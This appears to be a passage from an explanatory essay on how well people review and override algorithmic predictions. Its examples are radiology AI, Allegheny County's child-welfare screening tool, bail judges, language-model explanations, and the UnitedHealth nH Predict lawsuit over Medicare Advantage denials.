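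The experiment is evidence against the idea that a list of inputs solves the problem. The researchers had told the radiologists that the program used only the X-ray, shown them 50 examples, and required them to answer questions about the instructions correctly. The radiologists knew, then, that the program had not seen the patient's history. But they had looked at the same X-ray as the program, and they could not learn from the list which features of it had affected the prediction. For this part of the overlap, a faithful explanation of the prediction might have been more useful than the list, but the experiment did not test one.

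Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, hospitals should give most cases either to the program alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions. In their calculation of the best division for one condition, airspace opacity, radiologists handled 51 per cent of the cases, mostly without the program, if a missed diagnosis was treated as very serious. The calculation used an old program, so the exact division would be different today. Dividing cases this way also has a drawback for patients, because nobody could override the program in the cases it handled alone.

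### Research in 2025 and 2026

The radiologists differed widely, and 48 per cent of them did improve on average with the program. The 2026 revision cites 2024 research that found no reliable link between this improvement and a radiologist's experience or unassisted accuracy. It also cites a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. If this holds up, a hospital might help its radiologists by showing them their own past results as well as the system's.

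In 2025 Agarwal and Moehring, with the economist Alexander Wolitzky, proposed a method for deciding when to show people a prediction. It does not require knowing how those people reason. According to Amin and colleagues, the method assumes that a person's chance of classifying a case correctly depends only on the probability that the prediction implies. Both groups recognise that this assumption usually fails when the person and the system use some of the same evidence, as they do in radiology. A hospital that used the method would still have to deal with this overlap in evidence.

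### Adjusting only for what the algorithm lacks

People often have information that an algorithm lacks but use it poorly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and to keep the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They call this naïve advice weighting.

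For example, a shop's algorithm predicts 100 sales for each of two products, which is correct for ordinary demand. Omar, the manager, knows that a promotion will add 40 sales of the first product. He has no extra information about the second, but underestimates its ordinary demand.

| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Omar's prediction | 140 | 80 |
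| Average of the two | 120 | 90 |
| Algorithm's prediction plus what only Omar knows | 140 | 100 |

Averaging makes Omar follow the algorithm too closely for the first product and not closely enough for the second, and no other fixed weight would be right for both.

In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. As expected, they tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which increased the prediction error by between 20 and 61 per cent. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the error by 25 per cent, even though the model remained a black box. In a third, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of information the algorithm lacked, which reduced the error by 34 per cent.

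This is the most direct evidence that a list of inputs can help people override an algorithm well. However, the participants were predicting sales and their mistakes hurt nobody, so physicians might respond differently. The radiologists also knew what their program's input was, and they still combined the evidence badly. A plausible reason is that a radiologist cannot easily separate her own impression of an X-ray from the program's, whereas a promotion is easy to separate from the sales data an algorithm uses.

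*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion about how to question people. Asking them only how far the algorithm's forecast should change because of facts it cannot use leads to more accurate predictions than asking them for a complete forecast. This is because people make random errors when they process information that the algorithm already handles consistently. A perfectly consistent person would do equally well with either question. Experiments with students and online workers supported these claims.

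A hospital could apply this by asking Ruth what information she has that the system lacks, and how strongly it counts for or against the disease. If the system never received the blood test, she can multiply the odds by 1/4 and leave the rest of the alert unchanged. But she should not always limit herself to such information. As the earlier example showed, her own reading of a scan is useful evidence even though the system has the same scan. The restriction works best when people's own judgment of the information they share with the algorithm adds little except random error.

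### Testing whether physicians know something extra

Before a hospital decides how freely its physicians may override a system, it may want to find out whether their disagreements with the system contain any information. Comparing accuracy will not show this, because an expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something it does not, if she uses her extra knowledge but uses the other information poorly (Alur, Laine and colleagues, *Auditing for Human Expertise*, 2023). Experts can also depart from an algorithm for bad reasons. *Auditing for Human Expertise* cites research that found judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team.

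Their test looks for pairs of patients whom the algorithm could hardly tell apart.

1. Match patients whose inputs are the same or nearly the same.
2. Count how many mistakes the physicians made about these patients.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the physicians' two decisions, and count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat this many times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

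If the physicians know nothing relevant beyond the inputs, swapping their decisions should make no difference on average. If the real decisions are clearly better than nearly all the swapped ones, the physicians probably used some other information.

A swap matters only if the physicians treated the two patients differently and only one of them needed admission to hospital. Suppose there are 20 such pairs with identical inputs, and the physicians admitted the right patient in 16. Random guessing would pick the right patient in about 10 pairs, and in 16 or more only 0.6 per cent of the time.

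Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians who had to decide whether to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A common risk score for these patients uses nine inputs and was arguably more accurate than the physicians. The test still gave strong evidence that the physicians' decisions reflected information missing from the score. A hospital that replaced the physicians with the score because of its accuracy would lose that information.

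The test has limits. Matched patients have only nearly the same inputs, so if the matches are poor, the physicians may merely have responded to differences that were also in the algorithm's inputs. The hospital must also be able to judge afterwards who needed admission. A negative result may mean only that there were too few pairs. A positive result shows that the physicians' decisions contain extra information, but it does not show that any particular override is right.

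The standard version of the test requires the hospital to know the system's inputs. If the supplier keeps them secret, the hospital can instead compare patients who received the same score, which Alur and colleagues treat as a special case. It would then check whether physicians could still tell which of those patients were ill. A positive result would not show whether the physicians had an extra fact or had interpreted the shared evidence better. But it would give the hospital a reason to consider their judgements alongside the score, even without knowing what the system had taken into account.

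## Noticing a wrong output with and without a view of the model

Alur and colleagues' test can show that physicians know something a score leaves out, but not whether they would resist a wrong score. A software fault in an American child welfare office let researchers study that question in real decisions. A series of experiments on apartment prices tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see the model.

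### A fault in a child welfare score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who suspect a child is being neglected or mistreated can call a hotline, and a screener decides whether to send the case for investigation or close it. In August 2016 the county gave screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each case from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance that somebody will call about the child again. The screener sees the highest score any child in the case receives from either model. If a removal score is 18 or more, the tool also flags the case, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

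Some of the displayed scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros in place of the true values. A family with a long record of contact with the authorities could therefore appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later from the correct inputs. Most were the same or close. Some differed only because information about the adults in a case changed as it developed. The recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, which is not necessarily the child's true risk.

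Screeners treated cases with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply following the display. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. The county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

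Screeners resisted wrong flags less. They sent 57 per cent of wrongly flagged cases for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged cases. But they were still paying attention to the tool. Among cases whose correct score called for a flag, they sent 58 per cent for investigation before the county introduced the tool and 71 per cent afterwards.

Two years later, the same researchers published a stricter analysis in a second paper called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They compared cases with the same correct score and allowed for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was right. If screeners had only been correcting the tool's mistake, the odds would have been equal. The likely reason for the difference is that the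 fault was not random, and the cases it affected were more serious than even their correct scores suggested. Once investigated, these families were also more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened.

The second analysis also found weak evidence that wrong flags misled screeners. They investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the effect is real, screeners may have investigated without believing the flag, because they had to persuade a supervisor to close a flagged case but not to investigate it.

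### What the screeners could see

The tool gave screeners a number without an explanation or a list of inputs. But they had heard what the caller said, which the tool never received. They could also look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct history while the tool was reading zeros. Many had learned to interpret those records before the tool existed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably explain the result, though they could not vary them to test this. If the county had replaced the records with the score, a screener who heard a vague call about a family with a long history might have had no evidence to question a reassuring score of 5. Screeners who started after 2016 might also do worse, because they never worked without the tool. The study is therefore evidence for giving reviewers their own access to the facts, but much weaker evidence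 that human judgement in general protects people from faulty software.

It is also unclear whether any screener noticed that a score was wrong. A screener who listened to the call, read the records and decided to investigate would have avoided the error even if she had never looked at the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, since a zero beside "earlier referrals" would have contradicted the records. They also warn that screeners might then have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

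### Apartment prices and a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what happens when people can see how a model works. In their first experiment, 1,250 online participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and the number of bedrooms. Most participants also had a model to help them, which they saw in one of four forms:

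| | Two inputs | Eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Participants saw how much each of the two added to the price | Participants saw how much each of the eight added to or took off the price |
| Hidden | Participants saw only which two inputs it used | Participants saw only which eight inputs it used |

The models were almost equally accurate and predicted the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group had no model.

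Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the true prices. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of these twelve were ordinary. People who saw the simple model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model did. Participants with a model estimated prices better than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

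The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would notice a wrong prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by 700,000 dollars. People who could see the model gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not, even though the 350,000-dollar figure was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, produced the same result.

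Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. People busy with the model's numbers may overlook what is unusual about an apartment. Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, participants priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes as well as those who didn't. In the other, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the model's workings again made people worse at correcting the price if they had no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who were warned.

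Seeing the model did help the researchers themselves. They knew which apartments it would misprice because they had noticed how much a bathroom added to its estimate. An auditor who is looking for faults and has time to think may benefit from seeing the model, even though someone pricing one apartment after another does not.

In both studies, people resisted the model's errors better when something other than the model had drawn their attention to the case, whether a caller's account, their own earlier estimate or a warning. This does not show that hidden models are safer. One study tested laypeople using a simple formula, and nobody tested whether Allegheny's screeners would have done better or worse if they could have seen inside their model.

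### Counting good and bad overrides

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a pilot misses a problem because no alarm sounded, or errors of commission, as when a physician treats a healthy patient because the software reported a disease. The opposite is algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust that leads people to reject a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when they have clear evidence that it is more accurate than a person. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where every method makes mistakes.

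The rate at which reviewers override a system is not enough to distinguish either fault from good judgement. Suppose three offices use the same tool, which is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and each case has two possible outcomes, so overriding a wrong output always corrects it.

| Office | Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | Right outputs overridden (of 900) | All overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
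|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Northern | 80 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Southern | 10 | 90 | 100 | 180 |
| Eastern | 90 | 210 | 300 | 220 |

The northern and southern offices both override 10 per cent of outputs. The northern office removes more than half of the tool's errors, while the southern office nearly doubles them, as would happen if its staff chose which cases to override at random. The eastern office catches the most wrong outputs but also ends up with the most wrong decisions.

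An office therefore has to measure the share of wrong outputs that its reviewers override, *w*, and the share of right outputs that they override, *r*. If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, overrides reduce the number of errors only when

*e* × *w* > (1 − *e*) × *r*.

With *e* at 0.1, *w* must be more than nine times *r*. Reviewers have to be more selective as the tool gets better. Overrides in each direction also need to be counted separately if one kind of mistake is worse. For example, closing the case of a child in danger does more harm than an unnecessary home visit.

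On this measure, the screeners were only slightly selective, overriding 43 per cent of wrong flags and about a third of right ones. But a "right" flag means only that the tool had calculated correctly, and a screener could still have good reasons to close the case, such as a recent investigation.

Usually nobody can recalculate the correct output, and courts and agencies, like lenders, learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. An office could instead ask experienced staff to re-examine a random sample of cases without telling them what the tool or the first reviewer decided. This would take time and would repeat any mistakes that the staff share.

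### Systems that explain themselves in words

The apartment model's explanation was a column of numbers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can generate explanations of a prediction in fluent prose, and experiments from 2026 give mixed results on whether this helps.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the two rates separately. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time.

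| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | over 87% | under 50% | 72.5% |

The "over 87%" is calculated from the other figures. If people corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers, they could have reached 72.5 per cent accuracy only by accepting nearly nine in ten of the right ones. The language model's explanations improved both rates, and only the people who read them did better than the model alone. But these people still failed to correct most of the model's mistakes, and they gave the language model's explanations the highest trust ratings.

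*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations of a system's predictions were. The explanations made people rely more on the predictions but did not make people's decisions more accurate on average. People who read persuasive explanations took longer to decide, and fewer of them outperformed the system compared with people who saw a neutral explanation or none.

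People can rely more on a model without any change in accuracy if they accept more of both its right and wrong answers. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, accepting 4 per cent more of its right answers and correcting 6 per cent fewer of its wrong ones would leave accuracy unchanged. The average would not show the harm to people whose cases are among the wrong answers.

The results may differ because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of an explanation against the text, which is rarely possible with a prediction about a person. The researchers did not test whether this is the reason.

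Links to evidence might give reviewers something to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research in which explanations and links to sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, although few participants examined the evidence. Allegheny's screeners had to look at the facts of a case to do their job, whereas someone given a finished answer and a link has to choose to do the extra work of checking the evidence.

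### When overrides make things worse

The strongest evidence against human overrides comes from bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data come from one American city and start in October 2016. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most chose no better than chance. These judges resemble the southern office.

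Bail judges, like the screeners, often know things that the algorithm does not, but only 10 per cent of the judges beat it on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Extra facts are not enough, because a judge may, for example, give too much weight to a defendant's manner in court. The average is a poor guide to how well a particular judge performs, and a court could learn from the best judges.

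Overrides can also make decisions less equal. Several researchers have found that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the racial gap was smaller with screeners making the decisions than it would have been with the tool alone. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners who used the tool investigated 62 per cent of calls involving Black children and 53 per cent of other calls, a gap of 9 points. Had the county investigated the same number of cases by score alone, the figures would have been 66 and 51 per cent, a gap of 15 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites other research that also found that workers' overrides reduced the tool's racial bias. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were fairer, since that depends on which children were in danger.

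A tool can also correct people's biases. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities among children with low scores. A worker who overrides a low score on a vague suspicion might undo this benefit.

More recent evidence comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports. The county had randomly given some teams a risk score based on 460 pieces of information. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for instance by saying the algorithm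 relied too much on the family's past or lacked context. The researchers found only two occasions when a high score changed a decision.

The caseworkers' objections may often have been right. Even among children with the highest score, only 35 per cent were likely to be removed from home within two years. But a team that discounts scores mainly when it disagrees with them will rarely learn that it has made a mistake. The transcripts show how people dismissed the scores, but we can't tell from them how many of those scores were wrong.

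### Green's case against oversight policies

Many governments rely on human review to make algorithms safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for it. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the system and weigh all the relevant information.

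He argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to catch its errors.

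A promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad tool and harder to hold anyone powerful responsible for it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green makes a similar complaint about the Wisconsin ruling on Eric Loomis, which allowed judges to use a risk score provided it did not determine the sentence. There is no reason to use a score that has no effect, and if it does have one, the judge's discretion has not removed the court's worries about the score's quality.

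He also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that no human is really deciding. Whatever its legal merits, an agency could pass that test by behaving like the southern office.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

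One objection to Green's first claim is that it is too sweeping. He mentions the Allegheny study as an exception, and the best bail judges are another. Some people do override well, and the apartment experiments suggest simple ways to help more of them, such as warning them about unusual cases or asking for a first judgement before the output appears. Green accepts that such methods may bring some improvement, and his proposal would permit oversight that is supported by evidence. The practical disagreement is therefore about who must prove what before a tool goes into use. Green's position is stronger, because few agencies could say how many wrong outputs their reviewers catch, and Allegheny's results exist only because the county disclosed an embarrassing fault.

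His second argument holds even if reviewers improve. He points out that good oversight would make an unjust system look more respectable without making it just, and that correcting false matches cannot fix a tool for excessive surveillance. This is true, but accurate testing and public approval could also make such a system look respectable. His argument is a reason to decide separately whether an agency should use a tool at all, but it doesn't count against reviewing the outputs of tools judged acceptable.

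Officials may follow an algorithm's advice because doing so protects them from blame. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice is less exposed to blame if the release goes wrong. Allegheny's approval rule may have had a similar effect, since a screener had to defend closing a flagged case but not investigating it. An agency that wants honest overrides should ask reviewers to explain a sample of the outputs they followed as well as those they rejected.

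Green is also sceptical of review after the event, because it depends on people who have already been harmed and may lack the means or knowledge to ask for it. This is a good reason not to make appeals the only safeguard. But a person who appeals can bring a payslip, a medical record or an account of what happened, which gives the reviewer something to judge besides the output. The reviewer is then closer to a screener who has heard the call than to someone checking a bare number. An agency could test whether this evidence helps by measuring how often appeals reverse wrong decisions and how often they reverse right ones.

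## Insurance reviewers and a predicted discharge date

American health insurers can count how often appeals reverse their refusals to pay, but few patients appeal. Both facts matter in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care after a hospital stay. The defendant is UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, whose subsidiary naviHealth developed the program. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run, publicly funded alternatives to Medicare, the federal insurance for older people.

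Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to his estate's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 July and stopped around 20 July, after two and a half weeks of physical therapy. UnitedHealth wrote to him that more days there were "not medically necessary". He appealed and lost. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

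### What the program estimates

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the whole paragraph containing this allegation. That paragraph also alleges that the program sets when payment stops, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the list of inputs.

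UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the algorithm's outputs, which include the estimated length of stay, the patient's likely physical progress, the intensity of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need afterwards.

None of these determines whether she is entitled to stay. Medicare covers a nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only there. An estimate based on similar patients can be right on average but wrong about her. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 12, 15, 20 and 33 days. The average is 18 days. If the insurer stops paying on day 18, two of the five lose care they need.

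### From an estimate to the end of payment

On the company's account, a stay can end as follows.

1. nH Predict estimates how long the patient will stay.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help set dates for reviewing whether she still needs the facility.
3. On each date, the coordinator collects her records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
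4. The medical director decides whether she still qualifies.

Coordinators may approve care but not deny it, and the company states that medical directors make all denials "without relying on nH Predict". It employs about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors.

The estimate can affect how many patients lose coverage even if the medical directors, who are physicians, never see it, because it can affect which cases coordinators refer to them. Suppose medical directors refuse coverage in one in three of the cases they receive. If coordinators refer 60 of 100 patients because they are near their predicted dates, 20 lose coverage. If coordinators would otherwise have referred only 30, 10 would lose it. The difference would be smaller if the medical directors recognised that most of the extra patients plainly needed to stay.

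The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' case, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase does not show how much the software contributed. Some of the earlier approvals may also have been for patients who no longer qualified.

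### Targets that discourage departures

In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on targets for staff. Citing their article, the plaintiffs allege that the company aimed to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. HEALTH CARE un-covered attributes the 1 per cent target for 2023 to naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth denies the allegations about targets and discipline.

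One per cent of an 18-day stay is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator could hardly extend any stay. If it applied to a coordinator's average, the result would depend on her patients. The five patients above need 90 days in total, exactly as predicted, so a coordinator with all five could meet the target without cutting anyone's care short. But a coordinator with only the two slowest would need 53 days against a predicted 36. Neither the complaint nor HEALTH CARE un-covered makes clear which target it was.

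Coordinators cannot deny care, so they override the estimate by approving more days. If approvals count against a coordinator and referrals do not, she has a reason to refer patients she would otherwise approve. She is then formally allowed to override the estimate, but doing so counts against her. This problem differs from automation bias, because she may follow the estimate even when she is certain it is wrong. Better training or an explanation of the model would not help her.

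Such a target would also distort the evidence of the program's accuracy. If all five patients left on day 18, all five predictions would look correct in the records, even the one for the patient who needed 33 days. If developers then added these stays to the database, later predictions would be based partly on stays that earlier predictions had shortened.

An insurer has a reason to monitor coordinators, because a coordinator who approved everything would waste public money. It could have independent physicians re-examine a sample of each coordinator's decisions and count both unnecessary referrals and unnecessary approvals against her.

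By September 2026 the court had not decided any of the main factual disputes:

| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's position | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends coverage? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Physicians, without relying on nH Predict | Left open |
| What happens to staff who depart from the estimate? | Discipline and dismissal | Denies this | Ordered the company to produce records about coordinators |
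| Can patients get their reports? | Staff refuse and call them proprietary | Denies this | No finding |
| Do appeals reverse over 90 per cent of denials? | Yes | Denies this | No finding |

### What appeals reveal about 10,000 denials

The plaintiffs allege that over 90 per cent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Both figures are uncertain. The plaintiffs state the first "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. The second comes from a report on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans.

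HEALTH CARE un-covered gives figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of refusals to authorise care in advance, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Taking 90 and 80 per cent as exact, 10,000 denials would divide like this:

| | Plaintiffs' figures | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 20 | 1,200 |
| Reversals | 18 | 960 |
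| Denials upheld | 2 | 240 |
| Denials without an appeal | 9,980 | 8,800 |

If every appeal reaches the right result, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998 on the plaintiffs' figures, and from 960 to 9,760 on the 2023 figures.

The reversal rate does not narrow this range, because patients decide for themselves whether to appeal. Three very different insurers could all have 1,200 appeals and 960 reversals:

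| Wrong denials per 10,000 | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48% | 3% |
| 8,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 9,200 | 10% | 30% |

At the first insurer, patients with good cases appeal far more often than other patients, perhaps because their doctors encourage them. At the third, they appeal less often, which could happen if the sickest patients had the best cases and the least strength to appeal. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth counts on patients' poor health and lack of resources to keep them from appealing.

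A reversal also does not always mean the original denial was a mistake, since the patient may have sent new records or become weaker in the meantime. The "90% error rate" in the complaint is therefore a claim about appealed denials, and is weak evidence of how often nH Predict misjudges a stay. But a very high reversal rate is a good reason to check the other denials. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found about 95 per cent of appealed denials of nursing-facility stays ended in approval, and 97 per cent where naviHealth had processed the request.

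A random audit would give a much better estimate of the number of wrong denials than the 1,200 appeals do. Suppose a regulator draws 400 of the 10,000 denials at random and asks independent physicians to read the full records, without telling them the estimate or whether the patient appealed. If they find 120 mistakes, the error rate is probably between about 25.5 and 34.5 per cent, or roughly 2,550 to 3,450 wrong denials. The regulator should also audit approvals, to find patients who stayed longer than they needed.

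The audit would not show whether nH Predict had caused the mistakes. To find that out, the company could hide the estimates from a random half of its coordinators and compare the two groups' referrals, denials and mistakes.

### How a patient appeals

UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs agree on the five stages of Medicare's appeal process. The patient first presents her claim to the insurer. She can then appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews coverage decisions, and later ask it to reconsider. After that she can go to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council.

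Under federal rules, a patient must receive written notice at least two days before her coverage ends, and her first deadline, to ask for a fast review, is noon on the day before it ends. If she loses, she has 60 days to request reconsideration. In the meantime she must leave the facility or risk paying for it herself, so winning later may bring a refund but cannot restore the weeks of therapy she missed.

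She may not know that a prediction was involved. The plaintiffs allege that patients and their doctors rarely see the nH Predict report. The company denies this and says the program informs members and their families as well as staff.

The report would probably not decide her appeal, because the reviewer has to determine whether she still needs daily skilled care, and her therapist's notes are better evidence of that than the program's estimate. If the plaintiffs are right that patients rarely see the reports and that most appeals succeed, people can win without inspecting the program. The report could still reveal a false input, such as a record that she lives with her husband when he has died. It might also persuade her family to appeal, if it showed them that the review date came from a forecast about other people.

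As with Robodebt, a successful appeal leaves the process unchanged for everyone else. The plaintiffs give this as a reason for bringing a class action on behalf of everyone whose benefits the company denied because of nH Predict.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about claims, and the court will consider whether the company complied with those terms.

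In March 2026 a magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. She also ordered the company to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors, but did not require it to hand over the program's data, rules or source code. That limit is reasonable in a dispute about who made the decisions, because training materials and staff records can help settle that question. But the plaintiffs will find it harder to test whether the estimates were accurate.

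The plaintiffs also claim that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review the company had promised. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had raised this defence too late. Elkins allowed the company to raise it on 1 September and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

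The plaintiffs still have to persuade the court to certify the class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the certification motion and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027, but in September Elkins asked both sides to propose new dates. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar case in Kentucky over the same program, brought by JoAnne Barrows and other members (*Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2023).

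### Rules that require a clinician to decide

In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued a rule that requires Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity by each patient's circumstances. CMS guidance from February 2024 allows insurers to use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but they cannot end care because of the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. Federal rules also require a physician or another suitable professional to review any denial made on medical grounds.

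A little evidence suggests that the rule or the publicity changed how coordinators use nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group says they have not used it to review requests for advance authorisation since May 2023. That was a month after CMS issued the rule and two months after STAT's first article about the program, but the company gives no reason for the change. Coordinators still use the program to help schedule reviews of continuing stays.

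Some states have passed their own laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona and Texas have also restricted automated denials. These laws are too new for there to be much evidence of their effect. They would probably do little for patients like Lokken, because the Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans.

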